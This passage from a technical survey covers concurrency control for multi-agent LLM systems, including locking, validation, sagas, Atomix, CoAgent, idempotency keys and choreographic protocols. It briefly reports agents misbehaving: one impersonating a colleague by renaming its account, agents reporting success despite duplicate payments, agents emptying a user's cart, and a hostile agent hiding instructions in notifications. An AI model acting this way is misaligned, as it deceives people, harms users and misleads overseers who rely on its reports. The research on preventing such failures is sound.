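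Step 4 makes the method work because it gives each task a moment when it holds every lock it will need. Two conflicting tasks can't reach this moment at the same time. Sorting the tasks by these moments gives an equivalent serial order.

If the shop used locks, both agents would take a shared lock on deploy.yaml at 10:00. At 10:04 Ines's agent would request an exclusive lock and wait for Viktor's agent to release its shared lock. At 10:06 Viktor's agent would do the same and wait for hers. The two agents would be deadlocked until the system cancelled one of their tasks.

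Optimistic validation lets everyone work and checks at the end:

1. The task reads freely, and the system notes the version of each item it reads.
2. The task makes its changes in a private copy.
3. When it is done, the system compares the noted versions with the current ones.
4. If they all match, the system publishes the changes in one step. Otherwise it discards them, and the task starts again.

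The shop's release service already does this for deploy.yaml. It would also have to check the library to catch the stale read, even though Ines's agent never wrote to the library.

Locking works well when tasks are short, because nobody waits long. Validation works well when conflicts are rare and tasks are easy to repeat. Agents' tasks can be long and expensive to repeat. An agent that holds a lock on deploy.yaml while it thinks for twenty minutes blocks everyone else's releases for that time, and it often can't predict which files it will need. An agent that fails validation may throw away twenty minutes of paid computation, and its next attempt may take a different approach and touch different files. Repeats also add up when many agents write to the same item. In *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), 16 agents wrote to one item, and validation rejected 85.6% of their attempts. If attempts are independent,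 an agent at that rejection rate has about a 54% chance (1 − 0.856⁵) of succeeding within five tries, and needs about twenty tries to reach 95%. Yang and colleagues conclude that neither method is better in general, and that the choice depends on how often tasks collide and whether waiting or repeating is worse.

### A refactoring job in Django

Mraz and colleagues show how such conflicts arise during a routine change to Django, a popular framework for building websites. Django's Signal component notifies other parts of a program when something happens, and before version 4.0 it accepted an argument called providing_args. To remove that argument, one agent first deleted it from Signal, together with the attribute that stored its value. Three agents then worked in parallel, each updating the callers and tests in its own part of Django.

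The plan assumed that these three agents would write to different files, but two of them also edited the same test file. The merge step combined their versions in a way that let one agent's test setup hide the other's, so the tests passed although some no longer tested what they were meant to. One of the two agents was also responsible for code that read the deleted attribute when a developer was debugging. The plan did not link this code to the deletion, so every task reported success and the error appeared only when the full test suite ran at the end.

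The error with the deleted attribute was not strictly a race, because the agent started after the deletion had finished. The precedence graph has only one arrow between the two tasks, from the deletion to the agent's task, so it has no cycle. Mraz and colleagues acknowledge that better timing alone would not have prevented the error. The orchestrator had information about the order of the tasks, but not about one task's reliance on an attribute that another had deleted.

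To measure what this costs, they ran four tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported on GitHub. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took turns as planner and worker, and the results are averages over five runs. The tasks ran under four schemes:

| Scheme | What may run in parallel |
|---|---|
| Sequential | Nothing |
| Uncoordinated | As much as possible, even where the plan sets an order |
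| Task-ordered | Tasks whose planned predecessors have finished |
| Conflict-ordered | The same, except for tasks that touch the same data |

On the Django job, sequential work succeeded without errors. Ordering by task alone cut the time by about 40%, but it brought back the overwrites and broken dependencies and saved no tokens (the units of text that determine a model's price). Conflict ordering succeeded with both models and ran 1.23 times as fast as sequential work. This cut the time by about 19%, so avoiding the errors meant giving up about half of the time saved by ordering by task alone.

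The conflict-ordered plan had an advantage, however, because Mraz and colleagues produced it by returning the failed plan to the planner and asking for the dependencies it had missed. The result shows the value of knowing the footprints, but it comes from a single job with a hand-written plan, and no orchestrator had discovered the footprints in advance. Results on the other tasks were less clear. One task came with such a precise diagnosis that even uncoordinated agents repaired their earlier mistakes, up to 2.4 times faster and about 26% more cheaply. In the remaining two, the planners misjudged the problem and produced defective plans under every scheme.

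### Taking turns, dividing the files, merging copies

Developers usually avoid these errors with simpler methods than databases use. The simplest is to let only one agent work at a time, which rules out every race between them. How much time this adds depends on how much of the work is independent. Khan timed agents that each wrote only to their own item and found that four agents took 5 seconds in parallel and 22 one at a time, while sixteen took under 6 seconds in parallel and 99 one at a time. On the Django job, where much depended on one change, the best correct parallel plan saved only a fifth of the time, so sequential work was a reasonable choice. But taking turns requires someone who can make everyone wait. Viktor, for example, cannot make Ines delay an urgent correction all afternoon while his migration runs.

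Dividing the files so that each agent writes only to its own prevents lost updates, as long as the agents keep to the division, but it doesn't prevent stale reads. Khan had four agents design a data pipeline, each responsible for one component and reading all four. Without validation, 590 of 639 saved changes relied on an outdated version of another component. With validation, none of 638 did, because the system rejected such changes and the agents tried again. Khan notes that the setup made conflicts this frequent, and nobody checked whether designs based on outdated versions were any worse. In another of Khan's experiments with separate items, agents that worked from outdated versions produced results just as coherent as those of agents with current ones. Many stale reads evidently do no harm, because the agent's work doesn't depend on the part that changed.

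Programmers mostly work in separate copies and merge them later. The version-control program Git supports this with worktrees, which are separate working folders that share one history. According to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), the advantage is that conflicts appear at merge time, when ordinary tools detect them, instead of during the work, when they go unnoticed. Working in separate copies is a form of optimistic validation, and it avoids holding locks while a model runs. The coding assistant in *KISS Sorcar* (2026) gives each task its own branch and locks the repository only for the few steps around the merge.

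Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, tested how much the separate copies contribute. In their system, CAID, a manager agent works out which parts of a job depend on which and assigns them to engineer agents, each with its own worktree. An engineer tests its work and submits it, and the manager merges it. If the merge fails, the engineer that submitted the change fetches the latest version, resolves the conflict and submits again. For comparison, Geng and Neubig put all the engineers in one workspace and told them to stay out of each other's files. They used two benchmarks: PaperBench, in which agents reproduce the code of a research paper, and Commit0-Lite, in which they write a software library that must pass its tests. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the scores in percent were:

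| | One agent | Several agents, one workspace | Several agents, separate copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 |
| Commit0-Lite | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |

On PaperBench, extra agents in a shared workspace did slightly worse than a single agent. Geng and Neubig say the benchmarks differ because the manager can use a library's files to decide how to divide the work, but has to guess when working from a research paper. Separate copies of the workspace helped on both benchmarks, but CAID took about 15% longer than one agent on PaperBench, at roughly twice the cost, and more than twice as long on Commit0-Lite, at roughly four times the cost. This is partly because merging and testing still happen one change at a time.

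Merging also misses some conflicts. Git compares lines of text, so it reports a conflict when two agents change the same lines but not when one deletes a definition and another adds a reference to it elsewhere. Tests can catch that if someone has written the right ones, but in the Django job the merge hid one agent's test setup and the tests still passed. The method also works only on things that agents can copy, so Ines's agent can use it for the repository but not for a payment that has already gone out.

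### Are most coordination failures really concurrency failures?

Yang and colleagues cite CAID to support their broader claim that many failures developers attribute to poor communication are really concurrency failures. They also rely on failure counts from two earlier studies, but assign new causes to those failures.

The estimate that miscoordination causes about a third of failures comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which sorted the failures in more than 200 records from seven systems into 14 types, a scheme called MAST. An early version put 36.9% of failures under "inter-agent misalignment", and a later one 32.3%, according to the blog post *multi agent systems fail like organizations*. The six types in this category are restarting a conversation, failing to ask for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring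 another agent's input, and acting against one's own reasoning. None of these requires two agents to access the same item at the same time, and the last happens within a single agent, yet Yang and colleagues attribute the entire category to stale reads and inconsistent state. Several of the systems also passed work through a fixed sequence of roles, which leaves little opportunity for simultaneous writes.

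*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the agents in these systems shared a workspace, so stale reads may still have occurred, but Cemri and colleagues did not count them. Khan also cites their study as finding that consistency errors cause 23–31% of failures in the LangGraph framework. However, LangGraph is not among the seven systems in the study's April 2025 version, and none of the 14 failure types is a consistency error.

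The other count comes from *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the position paper. The benchmark splits the data for a problem, such as finding the largest number, among up to 100 agents and requires all of them to reach the correct answer. Of the runs analysed for failures, 37.2% involved agents submitting an answer too early and 29.9% involved agents ending with different answers. Yang and colleagues add these figures together and attribute 67.1% of failures to concurrency.

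Adding the two percentages is wrong because both are shares of all 301 analysed runs, including 153 successful ones, and because 67 runs had both problems. The published numbers imply that between 61% and 91% of the failed runs had at least one of the problems, so 67.1% could be about right by coincidence.

A bigger problem is that the cause they assign doesn't fit Silo-Bench. Its agents already work in synchronised rounds, in which all act at once and messages become visible at the start of the next round. Each agent's piece of the data never changes. One agent submitted after hearing from only 28 of 100 agents, so its mistake was stopping too early, not reading data that another agent had since changed. Making it wait for everyone would have helped, and Liu and colleagues do recommend explicit checkpoints. But they consider reasoning the main weakness, because agents often gathered the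 information they needed and still combined it incorrectly. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) likewise attributes 3,211 failed runs of deliberating agents mostly to failures of repair, verification and agreement.

The relabelling is therefore not justified, and neither count shows how common concurrency failures are. CAID's comparison of workspaces is better evidence, because it changed how the agents shared files and kept the model the same. Even there, other factors mattered at least as much. Two CAID runs on the same library passed 8.7% and 34.3% of the tests, because in the weaker run the manager never assigned anyone to a file that much of the rest depended on. Yang and colleagues limit their claim to agents that read or change shared state during long periods of thinking. For such agents, including the shop's two, the hazards are real, however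 common these failures are across all systems.

### Recording what an agent has read

To validate a change, a system has to know its footprint. Writes are fairly easy to record, since they have to arrive somewhere. Reads are harder. Agents could declare them, but they may forget some or list too many. Mraz and colleagues propose recording everything that an agent receives through its tool calls and task instructions. Khan's S-Bus, a server that stands between the agents and the items they share, does part of this automatically:

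1. When an agent fetches an item, the server logs the item's name and version under that agent's name.
2. When the agent wants to save a change, it states which version of the item it started from.
3. The server briefly locks the shared items and compares every version in the agent's log with the current one.
4. If any item has changed, the server refuses the save and the agent has to read again. If not, it saves the change and raises the item's version number.

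In the shop example, the log would show that Ines's agent had read version 3 of the library. After Viktor's agent renamed the function, the library would be at version 4, so the server would refuse Ines's agent's code even though nobody else had touched the file it was editing. Khan compared this check with the strictest mode of the database PostgreSQL and with Redis, another data store. None of the three let a stale change through in 427,308 refused conflicts. The validation is therefore not new, but S-Bus removes the need for agents to declare what they read.

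The log records only what passes through the server. Khan found that, on one set of programming tasks, 74% of agents' references to shared items were to items the agent had not fetched in the same step. This share ranged from 51% to 84% across kinds of task, and it fell to 7% in a different setup where agents fetched every item at every step.

These figures overstate how much the log misses, because an agent that mentions an item from memory has usually fetched it earlier. The server keeps those earlier entries and still compares their versions when the agent saves. Over a whole session, the log contained 99.8% of the items that agents reported using. A human reviewer judged about half of such reports to be exaggerated, but removing the false reports would leave nearly all the true ones covered, so this finding does not support Khan's estimate that true coverage is below 70%. The uncertainty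 lies in influences that agents don't report, such as a fact they received in another agent's message.

If Viktor's agent searches for callers of a function and finds none, another agent may later add one in a new file. The server could not have logged a version of that file at the time of the search, and Khan lists this case among those S-Bus does not prevent. Recording more of what agents read can create false conflicts, because an agent that skims an entire repository will appear to conflict with everyone who changes any of it. Designers therefore have to choose whether to track files, single functions or only what callers rely on functions to do. S-Bus also relies on agents to identify themselves truthfully in their requests. Khan has planned but not yet built the signatures that would stop one agent from posing as another.

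Even with a complete log, agents would still have to decide what to do about a conflict. Khan had several agents write to a single shared document, with validation to prevent any contribution from being lost. The agents retried until the server accepted their text, but nothing required them to reconcile it with what the others had written. No contribution was lost, but every resulting document contradicted itself, compared with 85.6% when there was no validation and later writers overwrote earlier ones.

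## Repairing conflicts and undoing actions

Optimistic validation needs a private copy to hold pending changes, and locking needs a way to undo the work of a task cancelled to end a deadlock. A repository allows both, but a running cluster often allows neither, as Lyu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *CoAgent* (2026). The cluster is a single live system at a single address. To see how checkout behaves with the new database library, Viktor's agent has to restart the real service, and customers notice at once. Nobody can undo the payment failures that happen in the meantime.

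Resetting an agent is much easier than resetting the cluster it works on. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the agent's effects on the world, which software can reverse only in part. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of a repository. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Resetting its context would have left the account renamed. They also used a language model to assess the records of 95 failed runs, and by its assessment, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. A reset can also do harm, because an agent whose context no longer includes a payment it made may make it again.

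### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed a way to undo long database tasks without making everyone else wait for them to finish. A saga is a sequence of smaller transactions, each of which takes effect immediately. The system guarantees that either all of them complete or compensating transactions make up for the ones that did. Write T₁, T₂ and so on for the steps and C₁, C₂ and so on for their compensating actions. If step j fails, the system runs

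T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁.

A release at the shop could form a saga:

| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| Write the new version number to deploy.yaml | Write the old number back |
| Start the new version of checkout | Stop it |
| Send a tenth of customers to it | Send all customers to the old version |
| Email customers that refunds are now correct | None, except a second email |

Undoing the steps in reverse order matters because a tenth of customers would reach a service that is no longer running if the system stopped the new version before redirecting them.

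Other tasks may have used the results of a step before the system reverses it. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) therefore guarantees only that compensation leads to a consistent state, which may differ from the state that would have existed without the step. In the paper's example, a customer returns a purchase after the sale has triggered an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list. No general rule can determine whether to reverse those as well, because that depends on store policy.

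*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to language-model agents. The system pairs each step with a compensating action and records which steps depend on which, so that a failed flight booking also cancels the hotel. Chang and Geng tested it on planning puzzles with models from early 2025. In one puzzle, after a traffic alert at 1:00, DeepSeek R1 produced a plan in which a driver left at 1:00 for an airport he had reached at 12:40. A log outside the model prevents such errors. But the puzzles involved only schedules, not real bookings, so they are better evidence for keeping a log than for compensation.

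SagaLLM also uses prompts to find the compensating action for each step and the inputs it needs. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, object that a model can get both wrong. In RAC, ordinary code logs every tool call and, if retries and alternatives fail, runs the compensating actions in reverse order. Tool developers can declare pairs such as "book flight" and "cancel flight" in MCP, and RAC uses a model only where no declaration exists. On complex problems, recovery led by a model used 1.5 to more than 8 times as much time and as many tokens as RAC. However, if RAC finds no compensating action for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. This is dangerous because some tools, such as those that send mail, have side effects but no compensating action.

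Sagas also start to help only after an effect is already out in the world. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, add a decision before that point:

1. While a task runs, the software records what it reads and changes. Reversible actions, such as a hotel booking, take effect at once, while irreversible ones, such as an email, wait in a queue.
2. When no calls are pending, the orchestrator seals the task, and nothing more can join it.
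3. The task waits until the orchestrator confirms that no earlier task can still touch the same items.
4. If the task commits, the queued actions go out. If it aborts, the software deletes them and compensates for the reversible ones.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this on 500 emails that should never have gone out, because the task behind each one later aborted:

| Method | Emails sent by mistake |
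|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Restart from a saved state | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly listed as reversible | 300 |

Two older methods also sent none once someone had added code to make them hold email. So the benefit comes from holding the email, and it depends on someone classifying the tool correctly. Methods for undoing actions are still uncommon in this field. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found one in only 27 of 435 works.

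### Why agents need a fixed order

CoAgent, built by Lyu and colleagues, lets an agent's model judge whether a conflict matters, which databases have never been able to do. If another agent adds a line to a log that Viktor's agent once skimmed, a database would make Viktor's agent wait or start again, but the model can determine that its plan is unaffected. If the change does affect the plan, the model can redo only the part that relied on the old value.

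The obvious design would notify every agent of every change to something it has used. Lyu and colleagues show with a small example that this can go on forever. Agent A has to set x to half of y, and agent B has to set y to half of x. Suppose both values start at 8. If A goes first, the result is x = 4 and y = 2, and if B goes first, it is x = 2 and y = 4. When they work at the same time and notify each other, this happens:

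| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 8 |
| Each agent acts on the value it read | 4 | 4 |
| Each learns of the other's change and corrects its own | 2 | 2 |
| Each learns of that correction | 1 | 1 |

Each correction makes the other agent's work outdated again, so the run never ends, even though neither agent makes a mistake. If the system instead ranks A before B and notifies only B, A sets x to 4 and stops. B sets y to 4, learns that x is now 4, corrects y to 2 and stops, which gives the same result as if A had gone first.

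### The CoAgent protocol

CoAgent's protocol applies this idea to any number of agents:

1. **Order.** At launch, each agent receives a rank. The run should end as if the agents had worked one after another in that order.
2. **Reads.** An agent sees the changes made so far by agents of earlier rank and by itself, but none by agents of later rank.
3. **Writes.** Every write to the live system takes effect at once, unless it is irreversible or a later-ranked agent has already overwritten the item.
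4. **Notifications.** If an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has read, the later-ranked agent receives the new value before its next step. It can keep its work, correct it or withdraw it. Notifications never go to earlier ranks.
5. **Misplaced writes.** If an agent changes an item after a later-ranked agent has already changed it, the framework undoes the later-ranked change, makes the earlier-ranked one and then reapplies the other. It skips this if the later-ranked change replaced the whole item anyway.
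6. **Finishing.** An agent can commit only after it has dealt with all its notifications.

Suppose Ines's agent ranks before Viktor's. Both read deploy.yaml at 10:00, and Ines's agent saves the refund correction at 10:04. Viktor's agent receives the new text before its next step and can add its own change to it, so the correction survives. If Viktor's agent ranks first instead, its save at 10:06 is misplaced because it comes after Ines's. Ines's agent has already replaced the whole file, so the framework records Viktor's version without putting it live and sends it to Ines's agent, which adds the refund correction to it. Either order can preserve both changes, but the later-ranked agent must do the repairs, so the two teams would have to agree on the ranks.

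The framework can easily hide later-ranked changes to files by keeping old copies. For a list of running services, it can save the list after every change and show an agent the right version. When a query has to run on the live system, the framework temporarily undoes the later-ranked changes. It then asks the agents concerned whether to redo them, so this step relies partly on the agents' judgment.

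The framework can restore a deleted database only if the data was saved before the deletion. Each CoAgent tool that changes something therefore has three parts. The first saves whatever an undo would need, the second makes the change, and the third can reverse it. The framework deletes the saved data when the agent commits, so it cannot undo that agent's changes afterward.

### What the proposition promises

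Lyu and colleagues sketch a proof that, if three assumptions hold and the framework follows the rules, the run is serializable once every agent has finished and no notification is outstanding. That is, the run is equivalent to the agents having worked one after another in order of rank, which is known from the start, and every shared item is in the state that this order would have produced.

Undoing and reapplying writes puts all changes to an item in rank order. Filtered reads and notifications give each agent the values it would have seen at its place in that order. Every arrow in the precedence graph of conflicting tasks therefore points from an earlier rank to a later one, so the graph can't contain a loop.

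| Assumption | What it requires | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Individual success | An agent working alone from a suitable starting point completes its task | The model's ability and a well-posed task |
| Well-formedness | Every action goes through a registered tool, touches only the items the tool declares, and waits until the agent has taken in its notifications | The framework and correct declarations |
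| Self-healing | A notified agent recognises whether the change affects its plan, and corrects exactly the work that relied on the old value | The model's judgment |

The first and third assumptions depend directly on the model. The second depends mostly on ordinary code, but partly on models too. CoAgent cannot give agents an unrestricted command line, because nobody could tell which items a command would touch. Instead, a separate agent called the ToolSmith writes tools on request, and for each tool it also writes a list of affected items and the steps for undoing the tool's changes. The ToolSmith may read the target system but not change it.

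Lyu and colleagues tried this on 71 cluster-maintenance tasks, starting without any tools. The ToolSmith built 25 tools, and all 12 that changed something had an undo step that ran. Agents with these tools solved 63 tasks, compared with 45 for agents with a free command line, and took 20% less time, so restricted tools need not make agents less capable. The results don't show that the lists of affected items were complete, and an agent that relies on an item missing from a list will never receive a notification.

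### The canary case

Lyu and colleagues tested the protocol on a live cluster where a faulty release had left three services running the wrong version. A repair agent had to find and correct them. A second agent had to prepare a canary, a trial copy that later receives a small share of the traffic, for one of the three services, called geo. The canary had to run the same version as geo.

Without coordination, the repair agent listed the services before the canary existed. The canary agent read geo's version after 4.5 seconds and created a canary with that faulty version at 6.1 seconds. At 8.2 seconds the repair agent corrected the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the canary was still faulty, and nobody would have noticed until it received traffic. Letting either agent finish before the other started would have prevented this. Dividing the items between the agents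 would not have helped, because they never wrote to the same item.

Lyu and colleagues then replayed the case under each protocol:

| Protocol | What happened | Total time | Canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | No overlap | 50.2 s | Correct |
| Uncoordinated | The canary agent copied the faulty version | 31.8 s | Faulty |
| Locking | After about 16 s, each agent was waiting for the other. The system cancelled the canary agent, which had to wait for the repair agent to finish and then start again | 53.1 s | Correct |
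| Optimistic validation | The canary agent finished, failed validation and repeated about 32 s of work | 63.7 s | Correct |
| CoAgent | The repair agent corrected geo at 15.7 s. The canary agent received a notification and had corrected the canary's version 6.4 s after the repair | 32.8 s | Correct |

Under locking and validation, the canary agent lost all its work, although only one setting was wrong. It had first surveyed the whole cluster, so every repair changed something it had read. CoAgent's notification identified the item that had changed, and the agent kept the rest of its work. The CoAgent run took one second longer than the uncoordinated run and used 20% more tokens than a sequential run.

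### Ten workloads with built-in conflicts

The canary case is one of ten workloads in Lyu and colleagues' main test. They took five office tasks and five cluster tasks from existing benchmarks and wrote a second task for each that was sure to conflict with it. Two agents, both running the small model DeepSeek v4 flash, worked on each pair. A trial counted as correct if its final state could have come from running the two tasks one after the other, in either order. They ran ten trials of each protocol on each workload, and a trial failed if the system cancelled the same agent five times in a row.

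| Protocol | Speed compared with sequential work | Token cost compared with sequential work | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncoordinated | About 1.5 times | About the same | Only 13% of trials correct |
| Locking | 1.04 times | Substantially higher | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic validation | 0.93 times | 1.83 times | 0.95 restarts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | 1.15 times | About 5% of trials wrong |

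CoAgent failed in 5 of 100 trials, each time because the agent received the notification but wrongly decided that it did not matter. With so few trials, the true failure rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 11%. A stronger model might do better, but longer tasks would offer more chances to fail. If an agent met twenty real conflicts and had a 5% chance of misjudging each, it would handle all of them correctly only about 36% of the time.

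Every pair was certain to conflict, so the test shows how the protocols handle conflicts but not how often conflicts occur. Validation's disadvantage shrinks when conflicts are rare or work is quick to repeat. In a test by Mohammadi and colleagues with short simulated pauses for thought, 82% of runs ended cleanly with validation and 84% with Atomix. With more than two agents, CoAgent might also send many more notifications, and agents use tokens to consider each one.

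### Payments, emails and other irreversible actions

If no tool can undo an action, CoAgent delays it until every agent of earlier rank has committed. Viktor's agent could therefore email an outage announcement only after Ines's agent had finished. If Ines's agent hangs, the announcement waits until somebody intervenes.

Other systems hold irreversible actions until the agent's own task is complete. *Cordon* (2026) makes reversible changes in a shadow copy, collects outgoing actions in an outbox, and checks the whole sequence before releasing anything. It can therefore block steps that are harmless individually but harmful together, such as reading customer records and then emailing an outside address. Holding actions works well for emails, since an agent rarely needs a reply to continue, but less well for payments if the next step needs the confirmation number. No system of this kind can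 guarantee that two held actions go out together. If a refund succeeds and the email about it keeps failing, Atomix can only record what went out and alert an operator.

People can also decide whether an action may proceed. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires explicit authorisation for actions that cannot be compensated for, which it identifies in advance. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) marks each action that needs human approval.

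Approval and holding do not help when an action's outcome is unclear. Suppose the shop's refund agent sends a customer the missing €20 and the request times out. The payment may have failed, or it may have gone through and only the reply was lost. A careful agent checks the list of payments before trying again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models in a simulated set of services. When told to act exactly once, the strongest models made a duplicate in only 0.5% of cases where the reply was lost. But they did so in 56% of cases where the first request was still on its way, because the list did not yet show the payment.

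Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this. Suppose an agent always pays again within some time T if the first request was lost. If the request is instead delayed for longer than T, the agent sees the same thing during that time, so it pays again, and the customer receives €40 once the delayed request goes through. Waiting helps only if someone knows the longest possible delay.

The solution is an idempotency key, a label that the agent sends with the request and repeats on every retry. The payment service carries out the request for each key at most once and answers repeats with the original result, so the agent can safely retry until it gets an answer. When Li made every service accept keys, agents used them 98% of the time, and the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key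 when they retried. Agents reported success in 90% of the runs with duplicates, so logs of their reports would not reveal such errors.

Changed keys may be more common when agents write code. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied simulated runs, mostly in a shopping application, in which a block of code failed after some of its actions had taken effect. It estimates that the agent's recovery left harm behind in about a quarter of these runs. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an action. In a small trial with one modest model, keys did not measurably help, because the model gave the same action a new key when it rewrote the code.

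Software could instead derive the key from the content of the request. Trofimov and Novikov calculate that this would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of 30 harmful recoveries. But it would also have matched necessary actions in 30 recorded runs, such as adding a product back to the cart after clearing it. In the shop, two separate refunds of €20 to the same customer would look like one. It is safer for ordinary code to create a key when the refund task begins and attach it to every attempt.

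Keys don't prevent wrong actions that happen only once, and some of these came from improvised cleanup. In three runs, the agent emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled beforehand. This is a good reason to prefer undo steps prepared and tested in advance, as in CoAgent, to ones an agent invents after a failure.

### Careless agents, hostile agents and outsiders

If an agent carelessly dismisses a notification in CoAgent, agents of earlier rank are safe because they never see its changes, but agents of later rank will build on its outdated result. The framework can't detect this mistake because it can't tell whether an agent was right to ignore a notification. The shop would need a separate test of the final state, such as checking that the canary and geo run the same version.

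The proposition does not apply if an agent is hostile, because such an agent violates its assumptions. The framework would still limit the agent to registered tools and hold its payments if it had no other access to the cluster. But a hostile agent with an early rank could repeatedly change a file, forcing every later-ranked agent to redo its work, or block their payments by refusing to finish. It could also hide instructions in a value that CoAgent delivers to other agents as a notification.

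Even if every agent behaves well, the promise covers only the state after all of them have finished. The faulty canary, for example, existed for several seconds before the agent corrected it. That did no harm because it was not yet receiving traffic. If it had been serving customers, correcting it would not have restored their failed orders.

Outsiders may also act on a value that the system later withdraws. Suppose the card processor's agent reads that the shop owes a customer €60 and closes the dispute, and CoAgent then undoes that entry. The processor does not take part in the protocol, so its agent is not notified. Mohammadi and colleagues accept the same limit for Atomix, where outsiders can see reversible changes before a task commits.

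*DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) handles a similar problem within a single workflow. In its example, an agent proposes meeting times from an outdated calendar, and the next step sends out invitations before anyone notices. Once a completed step has used an earlier step's result, DART does not reverse the earlier step alone but restarts the whole task. This avoids a mismatch between the two steps, but it can't remove the invitations from people's inboxes. For values that outsiders rely on, it is safer to treat publication as irreversible. The shop could show the processor's agent only committed refunds, though its answers would then sometimes be a few minutes late.

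## Fixing the rules of interaction in advance

CoAgent lets agents collide and then helps them repair the damage. Developers can also rule out some collisions beforehand, because they know which steps must come before others. For example, Ines and Viktor know before their agents start that nobody may release the refund correction until the head of engineering approves it, and that Viktor's agent needs the new version number before it restarts checkout.

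Suppose each team writes its own agent's program. Ines's agent asks for approval, releases the correction and sends Viktor's agent the version number. Viktor's agent waits for the number and then restarts the services. If the head of engineering refuses approval, Ines's agent stops without sending a number and Viktor's agent waits forever, even though both programs look sensible. This is a deadlock, like the one between two agents waiting for each other's locks, and tests will miss it unless they include a refusal. A2A's task states would not prevent it, since they show the progress of a single task but not which agent must message which next.

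Developers usually program each participant separately, and the behaviour of the whole system emerges from their interactions, as *Mech* (2026) explains. In choreographic programming, they instead write one global description of who sends what to whom, called a choreography, and a compiler derives each participant's program from it, a step called projection. A line such as "Ines's agent sends the version number to Viktor's agent" produces the sending step in one program and the receiving step in the other, so neither can be missing and both handle the same type of data.

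### A protocol for two agents and an approver

Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, adapt this idea to language models. Message sequence charts are standard diagrams from telecommunications, in which each participant has a vertical line and each message is an arrow between two lines. Bollig and colleagues turn them into a small programming language:

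| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| msg A(x) -> B(y) | A sends x, and B stores it as y |
| act A: y = f(x) | A computes y from x on its own |
| P; Q | Each participant does its part of P, then its part of Q |
| if c@B then P else Q | B alone decides between P and Q |
| while c@B do P exit Q | B alone decides whether to repeat P or go on to Q |

The function f can be a model call, a tool call or a human decision. The language fixes only the types of f's inputs and outputs. All unpredictable behaviour therefore happens inside the "act" steps, and the messages around them can be analysed without knowing what a model will write.

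In a simplified version of this notation, the shop's protocol could look like this, with Ines's agent as Payments and Viktor's as Platform:

```
act Payments: change = prepare_fix()
msg Payments(change) -> Approver(change)
act Approver: ok = review(change)
if ok @ Approver then
    act Payments: version = release(change)
    msg Payments(version) -> Platform(version)
    act Platform: restart_services(version)
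else
    act Platform: restart_services(old_version)
```

Projection goes through the description line by line and keeps, for each participant, only the steps that involve it. It also adds the messages marked with a plus sign:

```
Payments
    change = prepare_fix()
    send change to Approver
  + receive decision from Approver
    if yes: version = release(change)
            send version to Platform

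Approver
    receive change from Payments
    ok = review(change)
  + send ok to Payments
  + send ok to Platform

Platform
  + receive decision from Approver
    if yes: receive version from Payments
            restart_services(version)
    if no:  restart_services(old_version)
```

The added messages prevent the deadlock. The participant that makes a decision sends the result to everyone who takes part in either branch, so Viktor's agent learns of a refusal and stops waiting for a version number. With n participants, this adds at most n − 1 messages per decision. Projection then always succeeds, whereas multiparty session types, an older method of projection, reject some global descriptions because a participant could not tell which branch the others had taken.

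They also handle messages that arrive out of order. Ines's agent may release the correction so quickly that the version number reaches Viktor's agent before the approver's decision does. An agent that handled messages in order of arrival could get confused. Here, each pair of participants has its own queue, so the version number waits in its queue until the Platform program has read the approver's decision from the other.

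Ordinary code runs the three programs and calls a model only for steps such as prepare_fix. Whatever the model outputs, it cannot start the release before the approval arrives, unless it has another way to call the release service.

### What the proof covers

Bollig and colleagues prove that the derived programs do what the global description prescribes. If one removes the added messages from any complete run of the programs, the result is a run that the description allows, and every run it allows can occur. They also prove deadlock freedom. Write M for any partial run that the programs can reach, and M ≤ M′ if M′ continues M for every participant. Then

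for every partial run M there is a complete run M′ with M ≤ M′.

This is hard to prove because the participants can be at different stages at the same time. Ines's agent may be releasing the correction before Viktor's agent has read the decision. The central lemma shows that participants who are behind can always finish the earlier part in a way that is compatible with what the others have already begun.

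The proof assistant Lean has checked all the results. Intuition is unreliable here. Work on formalising choreographies in Lean for *Mech* showed that the execution rules described informally in earlier literature allowed deadlocks.

In terms of safety and liveness, the agents never get into a state from which they cannot finish, which is a safety property. Whether they do finish depends on further assumptions:

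- The queues deliver every message, in order, and never fill up.
- Every action returns a result. If a model call hangs, everyone who needs its result waits too. Bollig and colleagues leave timeouts to future work.
- Every loop ends at some point.
- The scheduler, which decides whose turn it is to run, does not neglect anyone forever.
- Every participant runs the program that projection gave it.

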